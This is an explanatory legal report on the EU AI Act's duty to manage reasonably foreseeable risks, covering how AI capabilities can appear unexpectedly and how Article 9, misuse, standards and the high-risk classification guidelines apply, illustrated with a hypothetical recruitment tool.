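# Reasonably foreseeable risk under the EU AI Act and AI capabilities that appear unexpectedly

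## The two sets of rules and the problem of unexpected capabilities

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, the last of which begins in August 2028. Article 9 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to identify and manage known or "reasonably foreseeable" risks. But AI developers do not always know what their products can do. Some abilities become apparent only when a developer trains a larger model, someone trains an existing model further, or a user connects a model to other software. The Act's text does not settle whether a company must manage a risk from an ability it did not know about.

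### Rules for systems and rules for models

According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. A system is the finished product that people use, and a model is the trained component that produces its outputs. The same model can be used in thousands of different systems.

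The rules for AI systems depend mostly on how the system is used. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. It imposes strict duties on high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in robotic surgery. Some other systems, such as chatbots, must meet transparency requirements. All other systems face few rules or none. These make up the vast majority of applications, according to *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, and include spam filters and computer games.

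A system can become high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. It may be a product regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Or it may have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. Article 9 applies only to systems in these two groups.

The rules on general-purpose models came later. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them, and Parliament and the Council of member states added one during the negotiations. Smuha's *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* connects the addition with the rapid spread of generative AI. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into many different systems. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are examples. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties, set out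 in Article 55 and a voluntary Code of Practice, because of what the Act calls systemic risk, which is large-scale risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

Both sets of rules fall mainly on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority for professional activity. Suppose a start-up builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model and sells the tool to a supermarket chain. OpenAI is the provider of the model, the start-up is the provider of the system, and the supermarket chain is the deployer. The start-up has the Article 9 duty for the tool, so it may have to foresee the abilities of a model it did not help train.

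Much of the law on systems depends on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Article 3 defines even "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. It does not define "capability" itself. In this report, the word means what a model can do when used in some way, whether or not anyone has yet seen it do so. A propensity is what a model tends to do. For example, a model may have the capability to write a threatening letter but little propensity to write one.

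### How a capability can appear late

Developers train a language model by using software to adjust billions of numbers inside it until it becomes good at predicting the next word in a huge body of text. They don't program its abilities one by one, so they have to test the model afterwards to find out what it can do. An ability can turn up later than expected in at least four ways. The examples below involve long-obsolete models, but the mechanisms are the same.

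One source of unexpected capabilities is scale, meaning the size of the model and the amount of data and computation used to train it. In 2020 OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model in eight sizes and tested them on arithmetic. The second-largest got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the largest got about 80% right. Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. They disagree about how many abilities meet that last condition.

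Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of data. OpenAI reported in 2021 that GPT-3 solved none of the problems in a set of short programming exercises. A smaller model of the same family, fine-tuned on public computer code, solved about 29% of them at the first attempt.

Scaffolding is software that gives a model tools, a memory, or the means to act in many steps, without changing the model itself. In 2024 researchers at Princeton gave a version of GPT-4 an interface for browsing files, editing them and running tests. It fixed about 12% of a collection of real software bugs, compared with about 1% for the same model when it was given some of the files and had to write the repair in a single response.

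Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. In 2022, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google raised a GPT-3 model's score on a set of arithmetic word problems from about 18% to about 79% by adding an instruction to think step by step. The model already had the ability, but the earlier test had not brought it out. A failed test therefore shows only that the model did not do the task when tested in that particular way.

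Who does these things matters for a legal duty of foresight. The company that trains the model does the scaling up. Others often do the fine-tuning and scaffolding, months after release, and an ordinary user can find a better prompt by chance.

### What applies when

The dates changed in the summer of 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* takes the changes into account, and the dates that bear on foreseeability are these:

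| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems with a use listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The rules on models are already in operation. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, require providers to reduce risks, fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission says the office intends to keep relying on technical discussions with providers first. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

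The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the part of the AI Act that includes Article 9. Accounts of the regulation's adoption give different dates, partly because it took several steps. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the date on the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, which is its official date. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

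The postponement is sixteen months for Annex III systems and twelve for regulated products. According to the amendments' recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles, the technical standards, the guidance and the national authorities that will supervise the rules were not ready on time. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only gained time. Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which is a separate dispute. But the description is fair of Article 9's wording, since the amendments skip from Article 6 to Article 10 and leave Article 9 unchanged.

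The changes do affect which systems Article 9 will cover. For regulated products, the Commission may limit the application of Article 9 where the product's own safety law gives equivalent protection. Machinery moves out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Older systems are also exempt in part. If the first unit of a type of high-risk system reaches the market before the duties begin, the Act's high-risk rules apply to that type only once its design changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 would therefore stay outside Article 9 until its design changed significantly. As the exemption is worded, discovering an unexpected ability in an unchanged tool would not make Article 9 apply.

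One recital in the European Union's 2026 regulation lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the requirements for high-risk systems address. This fits poorly with an article about what providers can reasonably foresee. A recital can guide interpretation but creates no duty of its own, so the phrase is only some evidence of what lawmakers think the rules are for.

As of early December 2026, there is also no reported judgment on Article 9, which is unsurprising because nobody has to comply with it yet. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) identified two cases before the EU's Court of Justice that invoke the Act, C-806/24 and C-245/25. Both concern Article 86, on a person's right to an explanation of certain decisions, and Smith thinks neither can succeed on that basis yet. EU Law Radar, a site that follows the court's cases, reduces the ten questions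 in C-245/25 to whether the Act covers software that helps a court's expert, how much explanation Article 86 requires, and whether it is too early to ask. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) describes a question from Bulgarian judges about whether a program that simulates road accidents counts as a high-risk system. The answers may clarify which systems Article 9 covers, but they will not explain what "reasonably foreseeable" means.

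### Foreseeing a use, a capability or a harm

Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. It does not prescribe a way of combining them. Engineers often multiply, so that a small chance of a grave harm can weigh as much as a large chance of a slight one. Either way a provider needs some estimate of the probability, and when a harm depends on a particular ability of the model, that estimate has several parts:

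P(harm) = P(capability) × P(use, given the capability) × P(harm, given the use and the capability)

Suppose the model inside the start-up's recruitment tool may be able to infer from the phrasing of a CV that an applicant is pregnant. In this invented example, there is a 10% chance that the model has this ability, a 30% chance that the tool will then draw on it when ranking applicants, and a 20% chance that a given employer will then turn someone away because of it. The probability of harm by this route is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.6% per employer. A provider that has never thought of this ability in effect sets the first factor at zero, which makes the calculated probability of harm zero, however likely the other two steps are.

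A provider might therefore have to foresee a use, a capability or a harm, and it can foresee one without foreseeing the others. In the pregnancy example, the use is ordinary and the harm is foreseeable, because discrimination in hiring is an old problem and an obvious one to check a recruitment tool for. Only the capability is unexpected. Suppose instead that an employer runs the tool on its existing staff to decide whom to dismiss. The provider knew the tool could do this, so the open question is whether it should have expected that use. Or suppose that most employers in a region buy the same tool and all reject the same few hundred people. The use and the capability are both familiar, but the provider may have failed to foresee a harm that no single employer causes.

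The definitions in Article 3 of the Act refer to foreseeable human behaviour, interactions between systems and harms, but none of them requires anyone to foresee a capability. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition of systemic risk refers to "reasonably foreseeable negative effects".

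A new provision in Article 5 comes closest. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited providers from marketing certain systems that can generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system has another purpose, the ban applies only where its "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not built in adequate safeguards. Under this provision, a system's capabilities can therefore make an outcome foreseeable. The provision does not state whether the provider must have known about the capability or whether it is enough that the provider could have found it. Because it belongs to the list of banned practices, it is at most an analogy for Article 9.

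Foreseeability can differ for uses, harms and capabilities because the evidence for each differs. To foresee a use, a provider can look at how people have used similar products and what its customers would gain by going beyond the instructions. To foresee a harm, it can draw on long experience in the field, such as hiring, lending or medicine. Evidence about a capability comes from testing models, and the provider of a system may depend on tests that another company ran on an earlier version of the model, without the tools the provider's customers will add.

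## What Article 9 requires, step by step

A "risk management system" under Article 9 is a set of procedures inside a company, not a piece of software. The provider has to set it up, put it into practice, document it and keep it up to date for as long as the AI system exists. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes it as a backup to the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Those requirements remove some risks, and Article 9 requires the provider to find and reduce the rest. Schuett analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal, so parts of the analysis need adjusting to the final wording.

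Article 9(2) divides the process into four steps, which the provider repeats over the system's life. The table follows the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, but the outputs come from ordinary risk management practice.

| Step | What the provider starts from | What it does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The intended purpose, test results, past incidents | Identifies and analyses known and reasonably foreseeable risks | A list of risks and their causes |
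| (b) | That list, plus the misuse it expects | Estimates each risk and decides whether it is acceptable | An assessment of each risk |
| (c) | Data collected after release | Evaluates other risks that may arise | Additions and corrections to the list |
| (d) | The risks identified under (a) | Chooses measures against them | Design changes, controls, instructions |

The start-up's recruitment tool is the example throughout. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined a similar system with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into strings of numbers that a computer can compare, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. The bank uses another company's language model without training it further. Suppose the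 start-up's tool works the same way and its instructions say its intended purpose is to rank applicants for supermarket jobs by how well their CVs match the job description.

### Identifying risks

Point (a) covers "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" that the system can pose to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use it for its intended purpose. This is the only step in which foreseeability limits the risks themselves. The Act defines neither "known" nor "foreseeable".

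Schuett proposes that a risk is known if the harm has already happened somewhere or is certain to happen. A provider would be treated as knowing whatever it could find out with reasonable effort, including what is in a public database of AI incidents. Under the same proposal, a risk is foreseeable if the harm has not yet happened but someone can already identify it. Schuett suggests that the effort required of a provider to identify risks should grow with the potential harm, and that a provider should find it extremely difficult to argue that a catastrophe was unforeseeable. The draft Act used only the word "foreseeable" here. The final text added "reasonably", which a court could naturally interpret as requiring more effort when the potential harm is greater, though the word can be read in other ways.

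The start-up's list would begin with discrimination. The tool might give lower scores to women, older people, disabled people or those who write in a second language. It might also reject people for reasons that no recruiter can work out. Supermarkets hire school-leavers, so the start-up must also consider applicants under 18, whom Article 9(9) names along with other vulnerable groups. To help providers gather evidence, Punzi and colleagues wrote 488 guiding questions on Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV. For a sample question on point (a), they suggest comparing the tool's outputs across demographic and linguistic groups and testing it on invented applicants with varied profiles.

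Whether the list includes the model's ability to infer pregnancy from a CV depends on how specifically the start-up has to describe its risks. The start-up could easily write that the tool may disadvantage pregnant applicants, but it is much harder to think of in advance that the model may detect pregnancy from the phrasing of a CV and lower the score. Article 9 does not specify how detailed the description must be. If the broad description is enough, the risk was foreseeable even though nobody foresaw the ability behind it.

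### Misuse

Misuse first appears in point (b), where the provider estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge in intended use "and under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". Nobody can estimate the probability of a harm they have not identified, so a search for misuse risks must be implied, even though point (a) mentions identifying only the risks of proper use. *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard on the subject from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, lists reasonably foreseeable misuse under risk identification.

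Point (b) is also odd because "reasonably foreseeable" describes the misuse, not the risks that follow from it. A regulator could argue that once a misuse is foreseeable, the provider has to estimate every risk it may bring, including risks that depend on an ability the provider never suspected. A court would probably not go that far, for the same practical reason. But the wording makes it harder for a provider to argue in its defence that it foresaw the misuse but not the consequence.

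Article 3(13) defines the misuse in question, and most of its phrases matter here:

- **"Not in accordance with its intended purpose."** The provider's own documents determine where intended use stops. If the start-up writes a narrow purpose, more uses become misuse, but it still has to deal with those it could reasonably foresee. The misuse need not be malicious. A note in the draft standard states that it can be intentional or unintentional, and another extends the relevant behaviour to all types of users.
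- **"May result from."** This is a low bar. The misuse has to be possible, not likely.
- **"Reasonably foreseeable human behaviour."** The thing to foresee is what people will do. An unexpected ability matters under this phrase only if it leads people to act in a way that the provider could have anticipated.
- **"Or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems."** This is the phrase that may cover scaffolding.

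Suppose a supermarket's IT department connects the recruitment tool to an AI agent that searches the web for each applicant and adds what it finds to the CV. In ordinary language, the tool is now interacting with another AI system, and together they can do something the tool could not do alone. If the instructions do not provide for this, the definition seems to fit. It fits less well when the start-up itself adds a web search or a memory, because those parts then belong to the tool and not to an "other" system. Using them is probably intended use, which falls under point (a). The definition is also unclear about whether "reasonably foreseeable" applies to the interaction or only to the human behaviour. The defined term is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which favours applying it to both.

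Recital 65 describes reasonably foreseeable misuse as uses that one may reasonably expect to result from "readily predictable human behaviour", given the characteristics and use of the particular system. "Readily predictable" sounds narrower than "reasonably foreseeable", as if the provider need only consider fairly obvious uses. But the reference to the particular system's characteristics suggests a broader reading, because people tend to use a product for whatever they find it can do. A provider that knows its tool writes fluent text should expect some recruiters to have it write rejection letters.

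The recital's sentence on misuse does not mention other systems, but an earlier sentence includes risks from the interaction between the AI system and "the environment within which it operates", which could easily contain other software. Under the recital, measures against misuse should not require the provider to give the system specific additional training, though the recital encourages such training where it is necessary and appropriate. Because the phrase "readily predictable" appears in a recital, it is at most an aid to reading Article 3(13).

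The most obvious misuse of the start-up's tool is to decide whom to dismiss. Suppose the start-up has 400 customers, expects 10% of them to do this in a given year, and guesses that each would score 25 employees. Then 1,000 people a year (400 × 0.1 × 25) would receive scores that nobody has validated for dismissals. Losing a job is a severe harm, so the start-up would have trouble calling this risk acceptable without further measures. All three inputs are guesses, but the start-up can improve them by asking its customers.

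### Other risks, and measures against them

Point (c) requires the provider to evaluate "other risks possibly arising", based on data from post-market monitoring. It omits the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" and is not restricted to the intended purpose. If the start-up's records show that applicants who mention a planned absence receive lower scores than similar applicants, the start-up has to evaluate that risk even if no one could have predicted it. Schuett argues that this step extends to unintended uses and unforeseeable misuse once the provider has data showing that they exist, and that this does not threaten legal certainty. The provider does not have to guess, but the step does depend on the monitoring system collecting the right data.

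Point (d) then requires "appropriate and targeted" measures for the risks identified under point (a). Read alone, this would let the start-up estimate the risk of misuse in dismissals and do nothing about it. That reading is hard to defend because Article 9(5) calls for eliminating or reducing risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which includes all four steps. Recital 65 also expects mitigation in light of foreseeable misuse.

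Repeating the process also closes part of the gap. When monitoring reveals a risk in the tool's intended use, that risk is known by the next round and goes on the list under point (a). Repeating the process doesn't make dismissals an intended use of the start-up's tool, so for misuse the argument depends on Article 9(5) and the recital.

### Risks the provider can do something about

Article 9(3) limits the whole article to risks that the provider may reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. The Council proposed this limit in 2022 for the risks in paragraph 2. The final version applies to all risks "referred to in this Article", so it also limits point (c), whose wording is otherwise open.

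"Reasonably" here concerns what a provider can do about a risk, not whether it can foresee the risk. A provider may clearly foresee a risk and have no duty under Article 9 because nothing within its control would help. A provider can also sometimes reduce the risk from an ability it has never identified. If the start-up's software extracts only skills, qualifications and length of experience from each CV and passes nothing else to the scoring stage, a model cannot score people on hints of pregnancy in their phrasing, whether or not the start-up knew it could detect them. A provider that says it could not have designed against an unknown ability therefore has to explain why general precautions of this kind were unreasonable, for example because they made the rankings much less accurate.

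A risk can also fall within Article 9 if technical information, such as a useful warning, would reduce it. A warning may stop a careless employer from using the tool for dismissals. It will do little against an employer who wants to discriminate, so whether that risk falls within Article 9 depends on what the start-up can change in the design.

### How much risk may remain

Under Article 9(5), the measures must leave both the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk at a level "judged to be acceptable". The preferred order is to reduce risks through design, then to control those that design cannot eliminate, and then to give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. In the example, the start-up would first restrict what the scoring stage receives, then have recruiters review a sample of rejected applicants, and finally tell customers not to use the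 scores for dismissals. Throughout, it has to consider what it can expect a supermarket manager to know.

Article 9 sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk and does not specify who decides what is acceptable. In practice, the provider decides first. Schuett argues that the provider cannot simply apply its own appetite for risk, because the Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. Schuett concludes that the provider must stop developing and deploying the system if no measure reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

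An ability that nobody has identified adds nothing to the provider's estimate of overall residual risk, so the provider may judge that risk acceptable when it is not. The 2021 proposal applied the acceptability test only to intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but the final text dropped that condition. A regulator could use the change to argue that the estimate should include some allowance for what the provider does not know about its model, especially when another company trained it. The provider could reply that residual risk is what remains of a risk after treatment, and nobody can treat a risk before identifying it. The wording supports the provider slightly better, though a cautious provider would leave a margin anyway.

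### Testing against thresholds set in advance

The provider must test the system to find the most suitable measures, to ensure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose, and to check that it meets the Act's other requirements. Article 9(7) allows tests in real-world conditions. Article 9(8) requires the provider to test during development as appropriate, and in any event before release, "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the intended purpose. A metric is a quantity to measure, such as the share of qualified applicants the tool shortlists, and a threshold is the value the system has to reach.

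Setting metrics in advance stops a provider from running many tests and then reporting only the ones the system happened to pass. The 2021 draft referred to "preliminarily defined" metrics, which Schuett took to suggest that providers might have to replace them as their understanding improved. The final Act's wording, "prior defined", fits that reading less well. The drawback of setting metrics in advance is that they can cover only quantities someone has already thought of.

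Suppose the start-up decides that the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women may differ by at most 2 percentage points. The tool shortlists 30% of the men. Unknown to the start-up, the model detects signs of pregnancy in 1% of the women's CVs, and the tool never shortlists those women. It treats all the other women as it treats men. The women's rate is therefore 0.99 × 30%, or 29.7%, which is only 0.3 points lower than the men's, so the tool passes. A test comparing CVs with and without the phrases that indicate pregnancy would have shown shortlisting rates of zero and 30%, but only someone who already suspected that the model could detect pregnancy would have designed that test.

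A broad test of outcomes can reveal an unknown ability if the ability has a large effect on a group that the test measures. If the model found such signs in 10% of the women's CVs, their rate would fall to 27% and the tool would fail the test. The start-up would then know that something was wrong but would not know the cause.

Tying tests to the intended purpose leaves another gap. A test of how well the tool ranks supermarket applicants will not show what it does when a customer connects it to an AI agent. A test run before release also will not show the effect of a later change to the underlying model, which Punzi and colleagues tell providers to prepare for. Article 9 does not prevent open-ended testing, in which testers try to make a system do things that no metric describes. The duty to find suitable measures is a good argument for such testing, but paragraphs 6 to 8 do not mention it.

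### "Foreseeable" without "reasonably"

Elsewhere, the Act sometimes says only "foreseeable", not "reasonably foreseeable". Article 13(3) requires the instructions for use to include "any known or foreseeable circumstance" that may lead to risks in intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to cover "foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risks". Courts often assume that different words in the same law have different meanings. If that is true here, a provider would have to tell deployers and authorities about some risks that it does not have to manage, namely those it could foresee only with more than reasonable effort.

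But it would be strange if the duty to warn required a more thorough search than the duty to prevent harm. Article 13(3) refers back to the risks in Article 9(2), which suggests that both articles cover the same ones. Recital 65 also switches between "foreseeable" and "reasonably foreseeable" within a few sentences. The difference between the two terms probably comes from loose drafting, so it is weak evidence of how far a provider must look.

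### How the wording changed

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 required providers to identify "the known and foreseeable risks associated with each high-risk AI system". In 2022 the Council proposed limiting this to the risks "most likely to occur" in view of the intended purpose and deleting the step on misuse. Parliament's amendments of June 2023 added "reasonably foreseeable" to the identification step and put misuse in the same step. They also added "including other AI systems" to the definition of misuse.

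The final text of 2024 took "reasonably" from Parliament, kept the Council's focus on the intended purpose and left misuse in a separate step, as in the Commission's proposal. This probably explains the mismatch in point (d). Parliament's version, which included misuse in the identification of risks, called for measures against the risks "identified" in the earlier steps. The final text kept that wording even though misuse was no longer part of identification.

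The rejected wording matters most for unexpected abilities. Under the Council's version, a provider could have left a risk off the list because it was improbable. Under the final version, the provider must list even an unlikely risk if it could reasonably foresee it, and considers the low probability only at the next step, when it estimates how serious the risk is. Lawmakers still added "reasonably", which shows that they did not want an unlimited search.

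### The unfinished standard

Companies usually comply with EU product law by following harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If the Official Journal cites a standard, the law presumes that a system built to it meets the corresponding legal requirements. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, an authority that disagrees has to show that the system does not meet them. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, as the Commission notes in its request for the AI standards.

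No cited standard exists yet for Article 9. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, the European Parliament counted one published harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that this standard's draft failed its enquiry, the stage at which national members comment and vote, and drew 1,288 comments. The standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

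The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, went to enquiry on 7 May 2026. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* lists its publication date as 30 March 2027, eight months before Article 9 begins to apply to recruitment tools. The German consultation ran until 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026) from DIN, Germany's standards body. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that would let the draft skip the final vote if the enquiry succeeds. Comments from the enquiry would then be left for the next version. The Commission must also check the published text against the Act before the Official Journal can cite it, which could shorten the eight-month gap.

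A finished standard could settle many practical questions, such as what goes into a risk file, what a test plan contains and how a provider documents its reasoning. The draft has a separate clause on identifying the characteristics of an AI system that relate to risk, and a requirement to search for unexpected abilities would fit naturally there. It defines testing as activities that help with the "discovery and evaluation" of a product's properties, and discovery is broader than checking thresholds. It also defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research. A provider might use that definition to argue that it did not have to try an experimental elicitation method, even one that would have revealed an unexpected ability.

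CEN-CENELEC's draft standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the levels. It repeats the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse almost word for word and adds the two notes on users and intent. Even a more detailed definition would not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means. A start-up that followed the standard but missed the pregnancy inference would still begin with the presumption in its favour. An authority could try to rebut that presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have found the risk.

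## When Article 9 applies to systems built on general-purpose models

Article 9 applies only to providers of high-risk AI systems. A model, however capable, therefore falls under Article 9 only as part of a system with a high-risk use. The model in the start-up's recruitment tool might also run a travel planner. If tests showed that the model can infer pregnancy from a person's writing, the start-up would have to assess that risk under Article 9, but the travel company would not.

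It is harder to tell whether Article 9 covers products without a particular use, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, which can plan a holiday or rank job applicants. The Act calls these general-purpose AI systems, and whether they are covered depends on what counts as their intended purpose.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, proposed on 19 May 2026, explain how companies and national authorities should decide whether a system is high-risk under Article 6.

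For most Annex III uses, the European Commission treats intended purpose as the only test of whether a system has a listed use. Having a person review the output does not change the result, and neither does the system's mere ability to serve a listed use. Software for evaluating tenders does not become high-risk just because it could choose among self-employed bidders, unless its use amounts in practice to selecting or excluding the person rather than the proposal.

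Adding a function can make an exempt system high-risk. The Commission would exempt a program that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications, because Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. A similar program that works out the qualifications itself, or that can also rate CVs against the description and recommend candidates, would be high-risk.

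Paragraph 12 of the draft covers products with many purposes. The European Commission would treat a system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses if the provider's instructions, contracts, usage policy or sales materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. This would apply in particular where the high-risk uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's functionalities and capabilities". A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help a provider whose examples or marketing promote the uses it disclaims.

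If a company sells an office assistant "for any task in your business" and the assistant can rank job applicants, then under paragraph 12 the assistant is high-risk and its provider has the Article 9 duty. The same applies if the company rules out recruitment in its terms but shows a manager shortlisting applicants in its advertisements. The assistant stays outside Article 9 if the company clearly rules out recruitment and the other high-risk uses in all its materials.

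In that last case some customers will probably rank applicants anyway, and the company may know it. This would be reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Commission's draft places outside the intended purpose by definition. But Article 9 requires providers to consider misuse only if their systems are already high-risk. The start-up has to consider that employers may use its recruitment tool for dismissals. Article 9 doesn't require the office assistant's provider to consider that employers may use the assistant for recruitment. A provider therefore gains a lot from a clear exclusion, which helps explain why the Commission wants more than a sentence in the terms of service.

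Since paragraph 12 refers to capabilities, an unexpected one could also affect a system's classification. Suppose the office assistant cannot judge recorded job interviews when it goes on sale, but a later update to its model gives it that ability. The update strengthens the case for calling the assistant high-risk, even though the company's marketing, which offers help with any task, has not changed. Paragraph 12 doesn't cover this situation. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission tells providers to assess the intended use before release.

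The guidelines still appear to be a draft as of early December 2026. According to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, the Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the same target. The final version will not be binding, but national authorities will probably start from it, and a company that classifies its product differently will need to document good reasons.

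### The dispute over paragraph 12

Business groups complained that the draft could make too many systems high-risk, as Borak reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (2026). BSA, a trade association for business software companies, wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses. BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) argues that a general-purpose system can by nature do many things, and that no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk use. BSA concludes that the Commission has replaced a test of what a system is intended for with a test of what it can do.

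This overstates what the Commission asks for. Paragraph 12 requires providers to limit uses consistently in their written materials and advertising, and it does not mention technical blocks. BSA has a stronger case when it asks which limits would be sufficient. Its formal response, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), requests examples of contract terms that would count as consistent limits, and the general principles in the draft contain none.

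The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) responded to the draft guidelines in a paper with the same title, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). DIHK points out that the Act already uses "reasonably foreseeable" for misuse, meaning uses outside the intended purpose, but paragraph 12 of the draft uses the same words to include uses in the intended purpose. DIHK adds that uses change over time and that nobody can define them all in advance. It asks for sample wording, a checklist and a simple template for self-assessment.

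The two meanings are compatible if they differ by what the provider has told its customers. A foreseeable use is part of the intended purpose if the provider does not exclude it, and misuse if the provider properly excludes it. But the Commission does not say this explicitly, and a company could easily confuse the two.

abeldantas, a member of the AI Act Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts that advises the Commission, defends paragraph 12 in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* and argues that the industry is attacking a rule that the Commission did not write. In abeldantas's reading, a provider can comply for the whole system, comply for the high-risk parts, or offer a version that actually excludes high-risk uses, but it cannot sell a product for everything and skip the duties. abeldantas also rejects the claim that providers cannot restrict their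 models, since they already train them to refuse requests for help with bombs or biological weapons.

That comparison is imperfect, because a request for bomb-making instructions is fairly easy to recognise, whereas an employer can paste in two CVs without their headings and ask which text better matches a third. A provider can discourage such requests but will not catch them all. The ones it misses matter less under paragraph 12, because a provider that has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment does not have to make that use impossible.

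The defenders have a better argument in the Act's wording. Sales materials help to define the intended purpose under Article 3(12), so a company that advertises help with any task has described a purpose that includes recruitment. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes that many providers of general-purpose products explicitly mention human resources or recruitment in their marketing, and these providers would have little to complain about. DLA Piper also reads paragraph 12 as creating, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, which the provider has to rebut in all its documents.

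The presumption is harder to justify for a provider that neither promotes nor excludes a high-risk use. Article 3(12) refers to what the provider specifies, and the fact that a use is feasible does not mean the provider has specified it. If the dispute reached the Court of Justice, the Court would probably uphold the rule on marketing but might reject the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses.

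### Who becomes the provider

Article 25(1) extends the provider's duties to companies other than the original provider in three situations.

| Article 25(1) | What the other company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market | A staffing agency sells the start-up's tool under the agency's brand |
| (b) | Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | A supermarket chain rebuilds the tool so that it rejects applicants without a recruiter |
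| (c) | Changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | A consultancy turns an office assistant into a service that ranks applicants |

In the first situation, the companies can divide the duties differently by contract. A "substantial" modification under (b) is, roughly, a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the intended purpose.

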